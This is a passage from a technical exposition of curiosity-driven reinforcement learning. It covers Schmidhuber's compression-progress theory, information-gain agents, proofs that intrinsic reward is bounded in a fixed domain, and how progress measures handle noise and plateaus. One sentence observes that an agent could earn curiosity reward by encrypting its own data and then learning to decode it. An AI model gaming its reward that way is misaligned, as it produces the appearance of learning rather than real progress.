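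Testing a compressor on its whole history takes longer as the history grows, so Schmidhuber suggests doing it only occasionally, perhaps during periods of "sleep", and giving the reward when the result is ready. The reward may then arrive long after the actions that led to it, which makes it harder for the controller to learn which actions to repeat. A compressor that never changes would produce no reward. In *Coherence Progress*, Schaul, Pape and colleagues proposed a separate measure of interestingness that works with fixed compressors.

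### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber uses the same bit counts to define two words that people usually apply to paintings and songs. On a web page, Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, defines the beauty of some data $D$ for an observer $O$ at time $t$ as the negative of the number of bits the observer needs to encode it. Interestingness is the change in beauty from one moment to the next:

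$$B(D, O(t)) = -\,\text{bits}(D \mid O(t)), \qquad I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) - B(D, O(t-1)).$$

(The 2008 paper leaves out the minus sign, which would make the most complicated data the most beautiful.)

Over the first ten playings, the melody's beauty rises from −320 to −50 and then to −44, where it stays. Its interestingness, the increase in beauty, falls from 270 to 6 and then to 0 when beauty is at its highest.

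Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving in bits a discovery. Newton's law of gravity can be written in a few symbols and shortens the record of every falling apple. Einstein's general relativity saved further bits by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions.

Both quantities depend on the observer. The digits of $\pi$ look random to a learner that tries to guess each digit from the last few, so it would never find them interesting. A learner that can search through programs might find a short one that computes every digit, which would let it compress the whole sequence at once.

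### Four designs, from errors to bets

Schmidhuber formulated the compression theory after he and his colleagues had built several curiosity-driven systems, which he regards as approximations of it. None of them tested a compressor on the agent's full history. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) summarizes the first two by what they rewarded, which was the predictor's errors in 1990 and its improvements in 1991.

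The 1990 design used a recurrent neural network, whose internal memory let its predictions draw on the entire past. The 1991 design had a weaker predictor but a better reward. Besides the version that rewarded signed changes in estimated reliability, Schmidhuber described one in which an extra network learned to predict how much the model's output would change when the model trained on the current event. The reward was the absolute value of that predicted change. Static pushes the model's output up one moment and down the next, so the expected change is close to zero. This version measures how far the predictions are moving, whether or not they improve.

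*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) describes an agent rewarded for information gain, which is how far an observation moves its beliefs. The agent keeps a table of counts. If an action has led to each of two outcomes twice, the agent estimates a probability of 1/2 for each. One more observation changes the estimates to 3/5 and 2/5, a total change of 0.2. After 100 evenly split observations, one more changes them by only about 0.01. The outcome is still just as unpredictable, but the reward shrinks as the agent's estimate of the odds settles.

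One way to measure such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities $q$ from the old ones $p$:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The divergence connects the 1995 design to compression because it equals the bits per event that the new beliefs should save, if they are right. An agent that thought a coin was fair and now thinks it lands heads 90% of the time should save about 0.53 bits per toss. Schmidhuber's later overviews describe the 1995 reward as this divergence. Storck and colleagues tried it along with two simpler measures, the total change in the probabilities and the change in their entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and report results only for those two, which worked best.

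The larger of the two test worlds had 100 states with 100 actions each. Every action had a fixed result except in one state, where all actions led to a random state. The true probabilities had a total entropy of 460.5. Random exploration needed 1.6 billion steps before the entropy of its estimates reached 459, and the curious agent needed 26 million. In the smaller world, which had ten states, the curious agent's estimates after 1,024 steps were more than 20 times as far from the truth as those of random exploration, and it took the lead only between 8,192 and 16,384 steps. As in 1991, the curious agent was compared only with random exploration.

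The curious agent learned to go to the random state as fast as it could, which was right until it had learned the probabilities there. But every other state soon gave no reward, so, as with intelligent adaptive curiosity, even a tiny reward from the random state would be enough to bring the agent back.

By 1997 Schmidhuber had replaced the single curious agent with two competing modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain". Each could write programs in a general-purpose language, propose one as an experiment, and bet on the result. If the other module made a contrary prediction, the system ran the program and reward passed from the loser to the winner. A module could gain only by predicting something its opponent could not. Once the opponent had learned to predict it too, it would no longer take the bet, and that source of reward would end. Neither module gained on average from betting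 on a coin toss, and because computation took time that could have been spent earning reward, random experiments left a module worse off.

The experiments could be purely internal calculations, so a module could look for patterns in numbers as well as in the outside world. This opens up more new domains than a robot can reach with its arms. Schmidhuber thought the design had many of the ingredients for a system that would never stop expanding its knowledge. He later pursued that aim with PowerPlay, which keeps searching for the simplest problem it cannot yet solve.

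### Boredom as a forecast

The dark room and the static bore the agent because it expects no further compression progress from either. Data with a learnable pattern can also bore the agent if the pattern takes too long to find. If the agent would need a month to find the pattern in one recording and an hour to find an equally rewarding pattern in another, the first recording bores it for as long as the second is available.

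This kind of boredom depends on the agent's prediction that it will make no further compression progress. The prediction can be wrong because it is based on the agent's experience so far, and data that have long resisted compression may still contain a pattern.

The dark room also distinguishes the theory from a related one by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, who describe agents that act to keep their prediction errors small. Friston and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that such an agent ought to shut itself in a dark room. Schmidhuber replies that his agent would leave, because staying brings no further reward once it can predict the darkness perfectly.

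A reward that disappears as the agent collects it makes the controller's task harder. Schmidhuber notes that when the agent returns to data that it could not compress before, some of the data become compressible and the reward for them declines. In 2010 he added that the reward may rise first, while the agent is learning the pattern. A good controller has to predict the decline, but standard reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to do this well, because it assumes that the same action in the same situation will keep bringing about the same amount of reward.

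A simple controller can keep choosing the melody after it stops giving any reward. Suppose the controller has recorded a value of 270 for listening to it and moves its estimate halfway towards each new result. One unrewarded playing lowers the estimate to 135, and a second lowers it to 67.5. The estimate falls below 1 only after nine unrewarded playings. If the next-best activity gives a reward of 5, the controller plays the melody six times without reward before switching.

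Schmidhuber describes an ideal controller that would make the best possible use of its experience and so anticipate the decline. It builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No computer could run the controller, but Schmidhuber suggests it as a standard for judging practical systems. He also omits the discount factor, so a reward counts equally whenever it comes before the agent's death. An agent with this controller would cross the dull corridor that stops a robot with a one-step rule.

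A less ambitious example shows how a controller can cope when each reward is available only once. In a world of red and blue boxes, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. No box is worth opening twice, but the controller can keep earning reward by learning to open the next unopened red box. To learn this, it has to generalise from the boxes' colour, because its records of progress cover only the boxes it has opened.

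On his web page, Schmidhuber describes agents that get bored with one skill, invent tasks that teach them a more complex one, and continue in this way "in open-ended fashion". In his 2010 paper, he acknowledges that intrinsic reward "eventually vanishes" in an environment where the agent can learn nothing new, and that external reward then takes over. The two statements are compatible only if the open-ended agent lives in a world, or can make one, that keeps providing patterns it can learn. Schmidhuber counts making new data as a legitimate way to earn the reward, so an agent that has learned all it can from its world could create new patterns to learn. However, an agent could also earn the reward by encrypting its own data and then learning to decode them.

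### Art, music and jokes

Schmidhuber argues that the same drive motivates people. In his example, a listener is choosing the next song. A song just heard ten times in a row is too predictable, and one with completely unfamiliar rhythms and harmonies seems like noise. The listener prefers a song that is strange enough to contain something new but familiar enough that the new part can be learned. On this account, fewer people enjoy Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music than pop songs because its structure is harder to hear, and people who have studied the twelve-tone method tend to like the music more.

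Schmidhuber's examples from the visual arts are his own drawings. He drew a woman's face on a simple geometric grid, after hundreds of failed attempts, and a butterfly and a vase from circles of a few related sizes. He reports that some people find the face beautiful, and that many enjoy discovering how simple the second drawing is. An artist gets the reward by making a pattern, and a viewer gets it by finding the pattern. He thinks scientists differ from artists mainly in writing the new regularity down formally, while a viewer may feel the progress without being able to describe it.

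Schmidhuber explains jokes with a line about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A listener who expected another F needs extra bits to encode the last word. A moment later the listener sees how the word fits what came before, and the whole line becomes easier to encode. Schmidhuber equates the fun with the bits saved. He compares this with learning to juggle as an adult, when he noticed himself grinning in the mirror each time he kept the balls in the air a little longer.

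In Schmidhuber's theory, interest depends on what the observer can still learn. This explains why one person can be bored by a piece that fascinates another, and why the same person can lose interest in a piece while still finding it beautiful. Earlier writers on aesthetics looked for an ideal ratio of the expected to the unexpected in a work of art, but such a ratio would make a work equally interesting to everyone forever.

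But the examples don't test the theory. Nobody has counted the bits that a listener's brain needs for a song, before or after learning it, and without such a count the theory can fit almost any preference. One can always say that listeners found a pattern in a piece they love, or that a piece they don't love was too simple or too hard for them. Many people also return for years to songs they know by heart. This could be explained by patterns they haven't yet exhausted or by external reward, such as the memory of a first kiss, which the theory explicitly sets aside. These explanations may be right, but they make the theory difficult to refute.

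Schmidhuber's definition of beauty applies only to patterns that the observer regards as comparable, such as two faces, but he does not explain how to tell which patterns those are. Without this restriction, a blank canvas would count as more beautiful than any painting because it takes fewer bits to encode, and few people would agree. The account of humour is also incomplete, because a geometry proof can save a student many more bits than a joke does without being funny.

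Schmidhuber called his evidence anecdotal and proposed an experiment to improve on it. People would predict sequences of events that contain hidden patterns of varying difficulty, and report how rewarding they find the task as they go. If the theory is right, the reward will be greatest while their predictions are improving fastest and will vanish when the predictions become perfect or stop improving. Psychologists have since run experiments of roughly this kind. When he wrote, the nearest thing to a test was 2005 work by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti, who found that information gain explained some patterns in human gaze better than certain earlier models did. Their result concerns attention to images and gives little reason to believe that saved bits are what people enjoy in a song or a joke.

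## Why the reward runs out in a fixed domain

Schmidhuber asserted that intrinsic reward vanishes where an agent can learn nothing new. Simple algebra gives a stronger result for a fixed domain: the agent's initial error limits the total reward it can receive.

### What one domain can pay

Let $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$ be the agent's errors on successive visits to one domain. Each visit after the first pays the fall in error since the previous one, and a rise in error counts as a negative payment. The total is

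$$(e_1 - e_2) + (e_2 - e_3) + \dots + (e_{n-1} - e_n) = e_1 - e_n.$$

Each reward is the drop in error from one step to the next, so the rewards form a telescoping sum. The intermediate errors cancel, leaving the first error minus the last. The last error cannot fall below the irreducible error, so the total reward from the domain cannot exceed the first error minus the irreducible error.

As the error on the toy falls from 8 to 4, 2 and then 1, the agent gets rewards of 4, 2 and 1. They total 7, the first error minus the last. If the error keeps halving, the total approaches 8 but never exceeds it. The static and the dark room give no reward, so the agent can get at most 8 from the whole room, however long it lives. A temporary rise in error doesn't raise this limit, because it gives negative reward. Errors of 8, 3, 5 and 1 give rewards of 5, −2 and 4, which also total 7.

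The same limit holds when the agent discounts later rewards. With discount factor $\gamma$ and one visit per step, the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \gamma^{k-1}(e_k - e_{k+1}) = e_1 - \Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=2}^{n-1}\gamma^{k-2}e_k + \gamma^{n-2}e_n\Big].$$

The weights in the square brackets add up to 1, so the brackets contain an average of the later errors, which can't be lower than the irreducible error. The limit therefore doesn't change. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the toy example's total discounted reward is 4 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 6.61, which equals the initial error of 8 minus the weighted average of later errors, 1.39. Gaps between visits shrink the later weights further, so an agent that leaves and returns can't exceed the limit either.

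Intelligent adaptive curiosity compares averages taken $\tau$ examples apart, so fewer terms cancel when the rewards are added up. The total is the sum of the first $\tau$ averages minus the sum of the last $\tau$. With the usual $\tau$ of 15, a region whose average error starts at 8 and ends at 0 could give a total reward of up to 15 × 8 = 120. This limit is larger but still finite, as long as the region doesn't split. If it does, both halves inherit the same record of errors.

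### Counting improvement over the whole history

Practice with one toy can change an agent's predictions about everything else, for better or worse. Bhaskara and Wang therefore start from a reward that covers all of it. After each update of the model, they add up the fall in error over every event the agent has visited so far:

$$r_t = \sum_{t' \le t} \big[\, e(x_{t'} \mid \theta_t) - e(x_{t'} \mid \theta_{t+1}) \,\big].$$

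Computing this directly would mean running the model over its entire history at every step. But adding the rewards over a lifetime of $T$ steps and swapping the order of summation makes most of the work disappear. For any one event, the error after each update is also the error before the next, so everything cancels except the error when the agent met the event and the error at the end of training:

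$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[\, e(x_t \mid \theta_t) - e(x_t \mid \theta_{T+1}) \,\big].$$

The agent can therefore receive, at each step, its current error minus its final error on the same event.

The toy shows that the two ways of counting agree. Suppose the agent visits it four times and learns nothing from the fourth visit.

| Visit | Error before training | Error after training | Toy visits in the history | Improvement over the whole history | Current error minus final error |
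|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 11 | 11 |

The equality is exact only without discounting. A discount factor below 1 adds a negative term, so the simple sum becomes an upper limit on the true one. Bhaskara and Wang let the factor approach 1 because they care about the model's final accuracy, not how soon the reward comes.

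The total of 11 is more than the 7 that plain progress gives, because repeat visits count the same reducible error again. This reward fades as the model learns, but the first error no longer limits its total. Suppose an agent learns slowly, with an error of $8/k$ on visit $k$ to the toy and a floor of 0. Plain progress gives less than 8 in all. Current error minus final error gives about 60 over the first 1,000 visits, and its total grows without limit even though the thousandth visit adds only 0.008. Compression progress favours slow learners for a similar reason.

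The agent can't know its final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang substitute an estimate of the irreducible error from their small second network, the critic. After each update of the model, the critic learns from the error that remains. Its task is easier than the model's because it predicts only how hard an event is, a single number, while the model has to predict the event itself. Mistakes that make noise look learnable tend to correct themselves. If the critic's estimate for a noisy event is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent keeps coming back, and each visit gives the critic another example to learn from.

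Schmidhuber's two early rewards are special cases of this one. Setting the floor to zero gives the 1990 reward for error, and setting it to the error just after the latest update gives a one-step progress reward.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. No model can get its average error in the right half below about 7.07. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives averages over five runs.

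| What the agent receives as reward | Final error on the learnable cells | Time in the learnable half late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true floor | 1.74 | 95.3% |

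The critic came within 5% of the true floor for the noisy cells by step 400, long before the model had learned the patterns. One-step progress did worse than random moves, which do well on an open grid because they soon reach the learnable half. A version of the critic that used a lookup table spent only 32.0% of its late steps in the learnable half and still reached an error of 1.91, so time spent there can't be the whole explanation.

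The failure of one-step progress also shows how the telescoping argument can break. As with the memorised flicker of static, training on a random pattern lowers the error on that pattern, say from 7 to 6, but the next visit brings a new pattern and the error returns to 7. The error after one update no longer equals the error before the next, so the terms don't cancel and static can yield a reward of 1 on every visit. Bhaskara and Wang also raised negative rewards to zero, so the agent was rewarded for lucky falls in error but not penalised for unlucky rises. The experiment doesn't show the reward running out, because even the best agent was still some way from mastering the grid when it ended.

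### The same limit in bits

A Bayesian agent holds a list of possible worlds and a degree of belief $w(\nu)$ in each world $\nu$. Its uncertainty is the entropy of those beliefs, $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$. Eight equally likely worlds have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one out.

Laurent Orseau, an AI researcher, built a curious agent on this basis. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, describes an agent that needs no teacher and no external reward, and whose only goal is to explore its world fully. The first version worked only in worlds without randomness. Its reward was high when it saw something to which it had given a low probability, so a screen showing one of 16 pictures at random could pay it 4 bits every time. In an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that this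 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.)

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain as the reward. If the screen is random in every world the agent considers possible, another picture changes none of its beliefs and earns no reward. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) puts the 1995 agent of Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the same family. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran both kinds of agent in a small maze with a source of noise. The surprise-seekers fixated on the noise and stopped exploring, while the information-seeker explored normally.

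Information gain has its own telescoping sum. Let $w_t(\nu)$ be the belief in world $\nu$ after $t$ observations. The agent's own forecast of the total it will collect over $n$ observations is

$$\sum_\nu w_0(\nu)\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log_2\frac{w_{t+1}(\nu)}{w_t(\nu)}\right] = \sum_\nu w_0(\nu)\; \mathbb{E}_\nu\!\left[\log_2\frac{w_n(\nu)}{w_0(\nu)}\right] \le \sum_\nu w_0(\nu)\log_2\frac{1}{w_0(\nu)},$$

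where $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the average over what the agent would see if world $\nu$ were the real one. In a sum of logarithms the beliefs in the middle cancel, just as the errors did. No belief can exceed 1, which gives the last step. The right-hand side is the entropy of the agent's starting beliefs, known as its prior. An agent can't expect to learn more bits than it was missing at the start.

Suppose a toy is hidden in one of eight boxes. An agent that can ask which half of the remaining boxes holds the toy gets 1 bit from each of three questions. An agent that must open the boxes one at a time, and finds the toy in the fifth, gets about 0.19, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.32 bits from the empty boxes and 2 bits from the fifth. Both get exactly 3 bits in total. The second agent's reward rises with each box until it finds the toy, so a limit on total reward doesn't imply a steady decline.

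Noisy evidence spreads the reward over many observations. Suppose the agent has one open yes-or-no question and a sensor that gives the right answer 90% of the time. The agent expects about 0.53 bits of reward from the first reading, 0.21 from the second, and at most 1 bit in total from all the readings it could ever take. A run of misleading readings can yield more than 1 bit, since the limit applies to the average.

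Some uncertainty may never go away. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before Tuesday can rule out. If two of the eight worlds would look identical whatever the agent did, it could expect to gain only 2.75 bits, and its reward would run out before its uncertainty did.

### An agent that explores less as it learns

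Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, used the entropy limit to prove that an agent's exploration dies away. Their agent works in episodes. In most it does what its best model of the world recommends, but sometimes it explores by letting a human mentor choose every action in the episode. The chance that it explores in episode $i$ is

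$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta \times \text{expected information gain from exploring}\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. Their Limited Exploration Theorem states that the expected sum of $p_i^2$ over all episodes, without end, is finite.

The proof needs only a few steps. The agent explores with probability $p_i$, so it expects to learn at least $p_i$ times the gain from exploring. That gain is at least $p_i/\eta$, which makes the expected learning at least $p_i^2/\eta$. The total learning can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so the agent forecasts a sum of squares of at most $\eta$ times that entropy. This forecast is an average over all the worlds on its list, and only one of them is real. If the agent gave the real world a prior belief of 1/8, the sum there could be up to eight times as large. (Uncertainty about how the mentor behaves enters in the same way.)

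Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds, the agent already knows how the mentor behaves, each exploratory episode settles one yes-or-no question, and ordinary episodes teach nothing. With $\eta = 0.5$, the agent explores with probability 0.5 until it has learned 3 bits, then never explores again. This takes six episodes on average, two per bit. The expected sum of its squared exploration probabilities is therefore 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which equals $\eta$ times 3 bits. The theorem guarantees only that the sum in the true world is at most 0.5 × 3 × 8 = 12, so the bound can be loose.

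If the squares of the chances $p_i$ of exploring in episode $i$ have a finite sum, $p_i$ must go to zero, but the agent can still keep exploring forever. For example, if $p_i$ fell like $1/i^{0.6}$, the squares would have a finite sum while the expected number of exploratory episodes grew without limit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses a similar argument, with a higher power than the square, to prove that another agent's chance of exploring goes to zero.

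No computer could run Cohen and colleagues' agent, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. The theorem also assumes that the agent's initial list of possible worlds includes the real one, which is a strong assumption for any learner.

### What the proofs assume

These arguments depend on four premises, and dropping any one of them removes the limit.

- The set of domains is fixed, and so is the behaviour of each. Every new toy adds its own first error to the total, so an endless supply of toys has no limit. A toy that changes while the agent is away can pay again, if the reward compares errors only within a visit and so never charges for the rise in between.
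- The measure of error is fixed. If an agent changed from centimetres to millimetres, an error of 8 would become 80, and learning the same thing would pay ten times as much. Something similar can happen when a system measures error on features that it is still learning, because its yardstick changes as it trains.
- Losses count against the agent. A reward that pays for gains and ignores losses could pay for the same lesson many times, if the agent kept forgetting it.
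- The prior has finite entropy. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that over an endless future the expected information gain may otherwise be infinite, unless the agent discounts it.

A belief with infinite entropy is easy to construct. Suppose an agent assigns half of its belief to a group of 4 worlds, a quarter to a group of 16, an eighth to a group of 256, and so on, squaring the size of the group each time. Within each group, the worlds are equally likely. Each group adds at least 1 bit to the entropy (a half times 2 bits, a quarter times 4, an eighth times 8), and there are infinitely many groups. In any one of these worlds, the agent would need only a finite number of bits to find out which world it is in, so its curiosity could still run out, but no single finite limit on the reward would hold for all the worlds.

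### A small reward can still get full effort

A shrinking reward doesn't necessarily make an agent try less hard. Effort fades in the agent of Cohen and colleagues because its designers made the chance of exploring depend on the expected gain. An ordinary reinforcement learner, like the one-step rule in intelligent adaptive curiosity, uses only a ranking of its options. It ranks plans by the total reward it expects from each, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves that ranking unchanged.

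After each visit to the toy whose error keeps halving, the sequence of future rewards is the same as before the visit but half the size. The best plan is therefore still to go back to the toy. Its twentieth reward is less than 0.00001, but the static and the dark room give no reward at all. The agent would lose its reason to prefer one action to another only if the reward fell to exactly zero everywhere.

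Aslanides saw something like this in an information-seeking agent exploring a maze. At step 200 the agent was still motivated to explore, although it had long since visited every reachable tile, because it still had a little to learn about them. It had no other reward and no penalty for moving.

In some designs, the shrinkage doesn't reach the part of the agent that chooses actions. Bhaskara and Wang divide each reward by a running estimate of how much recent rewards vary, so that rewards of very different sizes influence learning similarly. If all the rewards shrank together slowly enough, the divisor would shrink with them, and the scaled rewards would stay about the same size. R-IAC chooses regions at random with probabilities that depend only on their relative progress, so regions with progress of 0.004, 0.003 and 0 get the same probabilities as regions with progress of 4, 3 and 0.

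Other designs do respond to the size of the reward. A common rule chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. If two options have rewards of 4 and 0, the agent picks the better one 98% of the time. If the rewards are 0.001 and 0, it picks each about half the time. An agent with this rule would therefore choose more and more randomly as its curiosity reward shrank, even with no outside reward to distract it.

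External reward changes what every kind of agent does. Suppose a lever next to the toy gives a fixed external reward for each pull, and the agent chooses between the lever and the toy at each step. The toy's rewards are $4\beta$, $2\beta$, $\beta$, $0.5\beta$ and so on, where $\beta$ is the weight the agent gives to curiosity. The agent chooses the toy as long as its next reward is larger than the lever's. Planning ahead wouldn't change that, since both are always available and the toy's rewards only fall.

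| External reward per pull | Paid toy visits before the agent switches, $\beta = 1$ | Paid toy visits before the agent switches, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 9 |
| 0 | never switches | never switches |

Even a very small external reward exceeds the curiosity reward fairly soon. At $\beta = 1$, cutting the external reward from 0.3 to 0.001 adds only eight visits to the toy. The slow learner, with errors of $8/k$, would keep visiting longer, making 88 visits before switching to a lever with a reward of 0.001.

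The limit on total reward also limits how many visits are worthwhile. The agent can earn at most 8 from the toy, however its errors change, and each visit means giving up a pull of the lever worth 0.3. Since 8 / 0.3 is about 26.7, more than 26 visits can't be worth the lost reward. A reward penalty for energy or time would have the same effect. If visiting meant no loss of reward, the argument would set no limit on visits, because it would require dividing by zero.

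BayesExp, an agent designed by the computer scientist Tor Lattimore, has a rule for switching between exploration and external reward. As Leike describes it, the agent checks at each decision how much information it could expect to gain by exploring. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold, it explores for a while, and otherwise it takes one step towards external reward. With a fixed threshold of 0.1 bits and a prior of 3 bits, the expected number of bursts of exploration in its lifetime would be at most 30. Lattimore made the threshold fall towards zero instead, so that the agent never permanently ignores small expected gains. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that the share of its steps spent exploring still tends to zero.

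Other agents value information only for the external reward it brings. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats bits this way, weighing what it takes to get each one against its benefit. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, also explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Aslanides explains that such an agent eventually decides its current policy is good enough, and that it can be wrong. It may then permanently keep a worse policy than it could have found, with much of its world still unexplored.

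## Boredom that comes too early, too late or never

The limits on total reward assume that the agent knows exactly how large its error is. A real agent estimates its error from a few recent mistakes, and its progress from the difference between two such estimates. It can therefore lose interest in something it could still learn, or stay interested in something it can't. Sometimes it never loses interest, because it keeps forgetting and relearning the same thing or because the world keeps changing.

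### Too early: the plateau before a breakthrough

Learning often stalls before it succeeds. Suppose the agent's error on a new toy is 8 on each of the first three visits and 2 on every visit after that. A three-visit window compares the latest error with the one two visits earlier, and a four-visit window compares it with the one three visits earlier.

| Visit | Error | Progress, three-visit window | Progress, four-visit window |
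|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | none yet | none yet |
| 2 | 8 | none yet | none yet |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | none yet |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the three-visit window, the agent gets its first reading after the third visit. The reading is 0, as it would be for static or a mastered toy, so the agent leaves for any domain that gives a reward, one visit before it would have made the breakthrough.

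The four-visit window gives the agent time to see the drop, but it also makes the agent spend an extra visit on every hopeless domain before giving up, and it rewards the same drop three times. It would fail too if the plateau were one visit longer. Occasional random visits would also help, since a single return to the toy reveals the drop, but they would take a long time to get the agent through a plateau of a thousand visits.

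Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, point out that such rewards assume future progress will be about as large as recent progress, which is false when learning reaches a plateau. They warn that an agent that compares its model with a very recent version may give up on hard material, while one that compares it with too old a version will be too optimistic about future progress.

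An agent's success rate can also plateau at zero. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues trained an agent to fetch any of 107 items on request in the video game Minecraft. Until the agent happens to get a diamond when asked for one, its success rate for diamonds is zero and so is its measured progress. The researchers added a small bonus for picking up any listed item, even if it was not the one requested.

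With tasks chosen at random, the agent learned to fetch 17 items at least 5% of the time. Adding the bonus raised this to 43, but it also led the agent to collect easy items instead of working on hard ones. Limiting the bonus to items the agent couldn't yet fetch reliably raised the count to about 70, and also choosing tasks by learning progress raised it to 82. The paper reports no run that used learning progress without the bonus, so these results don't show how many items the agent would have learned to fetch with learning progress alone.

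### Too late: noise that looks like learning

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time and can't improve. It measures its success rate over some number of attempts, measures it again over the same number, and treats the difference as progress. Chance alone makes the two rates differ:

| Attempts behind each estimate | Average size of the difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.10 |
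| 200 | 0.04 |

An agent rewarded for absolute progress, which counts losses as well as gains, would keep receiving these rewards forever. Clipped progress, which counts only gains, would give half as much reward. Signed progress would average zero, but an agent that always picks the option with the highest recent score would still favor options that scored well by chance.

More attempts reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many. The system in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) scores its learner on ten targets every 1,000 steps and compares the latest three scores with the three before them. Each set of three scores is like an estimate from 30 attempts, and the measure always depends on results from thousands of steps ago.

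Kanitscheider and colleagues describe the choice of time scale as a trade-off. Over a short interval the agent measures noise, and over a long one it misses recent changes. They measure progress as the difference between two running averages rather than two snapshots. The fast average follows the success rate, and the slow average follows the fast one.

This measure also lags. Suppose the success rate jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. At every check, the fast average moves halfway towards the success rate, and the slow average moves halfway towards the fast one. The fast average reads 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94, and the slow one reads 0.25, 0.5, 0.69 and 0.81. Measured progress, the gap between them, is 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.13, even though the agent has already mastered the task. Kanitscheider and colleagues partly correct for this by giving more weight to tasks with low success rates, which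 the agent has only begun to learn.

Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020), in *Tracking Emotions*, adjust the window during learning. Their simulated robot fits a line to its recent overall error and uses the slope to set how many past errors it keeps for each goal. They reason that a robot should check its results carefully when it is doing badly and can free up resources when it is doing well. The robot measures its overall error on a test set recorded in advance, which it wouldn't have in an unfamiliar place.

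Another remedy is to measure something less noisy than raw sensor readings. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes agents whose intrinsic reward is the size of their error in predicting future reward, which is a single number rather than a whole image. These agents avoid the noise of predicting every pixel, but they learn only what is relevant to the reward they predict.

Noise can also hide real learning. Hou and colleagues prove that a reward based on one particular old model can be negative even when the agent has gained information, because that model may have predicted well by chance. Their reward instead uses the old model's expected error. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, this reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gained, and it is zero when the agent has learned nothing. The proof gives only a lower limit, so a large reward can still accompany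 a small gain in information.

### Comparing the model with a slowly updated copy

To see improvement over a long stretch, an agent could store old versions of its model and compare the current one with a version from long ago. With large neural networks this takes too much memory, and Kim and colleagues found it impractical to look back more than three updates. They keep one extra copy, which follows the current model slowly:

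$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \kappa\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\kappa)\,\theta_{\text{new}}, \qquad r = e(x \mid \theta_{\text{old}}) - e(x \mid \theta_{\text{new}}).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is the current model, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the copy, and $e$ is the error on the latest observation $x$. With $\kappa = 0.9995$, the value they used, model versions more than about 1,400 updates old make up half of the copy.

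Both models predict the same observation, so a random flicker that neither can predict gives them about the same error, which largely cancels out. The agent also computes the reward before it trains on the observation, so it gets no reward for memorising the flicker. A slow copy also helps with plateaus, because it reflects a much earlier state of the model, but the agent keeps being rewarded for a breakthrough until the copy catches up.

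They tested this with a simulated agent in the middle of a room. The agent could only turn to watch spheres in the four corners, and it had to learn to predict their movements. In the mixed world, one sphere stayed still, one moved back and forth, one wandered at random, and the fourth corner showed lifelike behaviour such as chasing or peekaboo. In the noisy world, spheres wandered at random in three corners. The table shows each agent's final accuracy divided by that of an agent that turned at random, averaged over eight kinds of lifelike behaviour.

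| Reward | Mixed world | Noisy world |
|---|---|---|
| Progress since the slow copy | 7.83 | 13.79 |
| Progress since one update ago | 2.20 | 2.46 |
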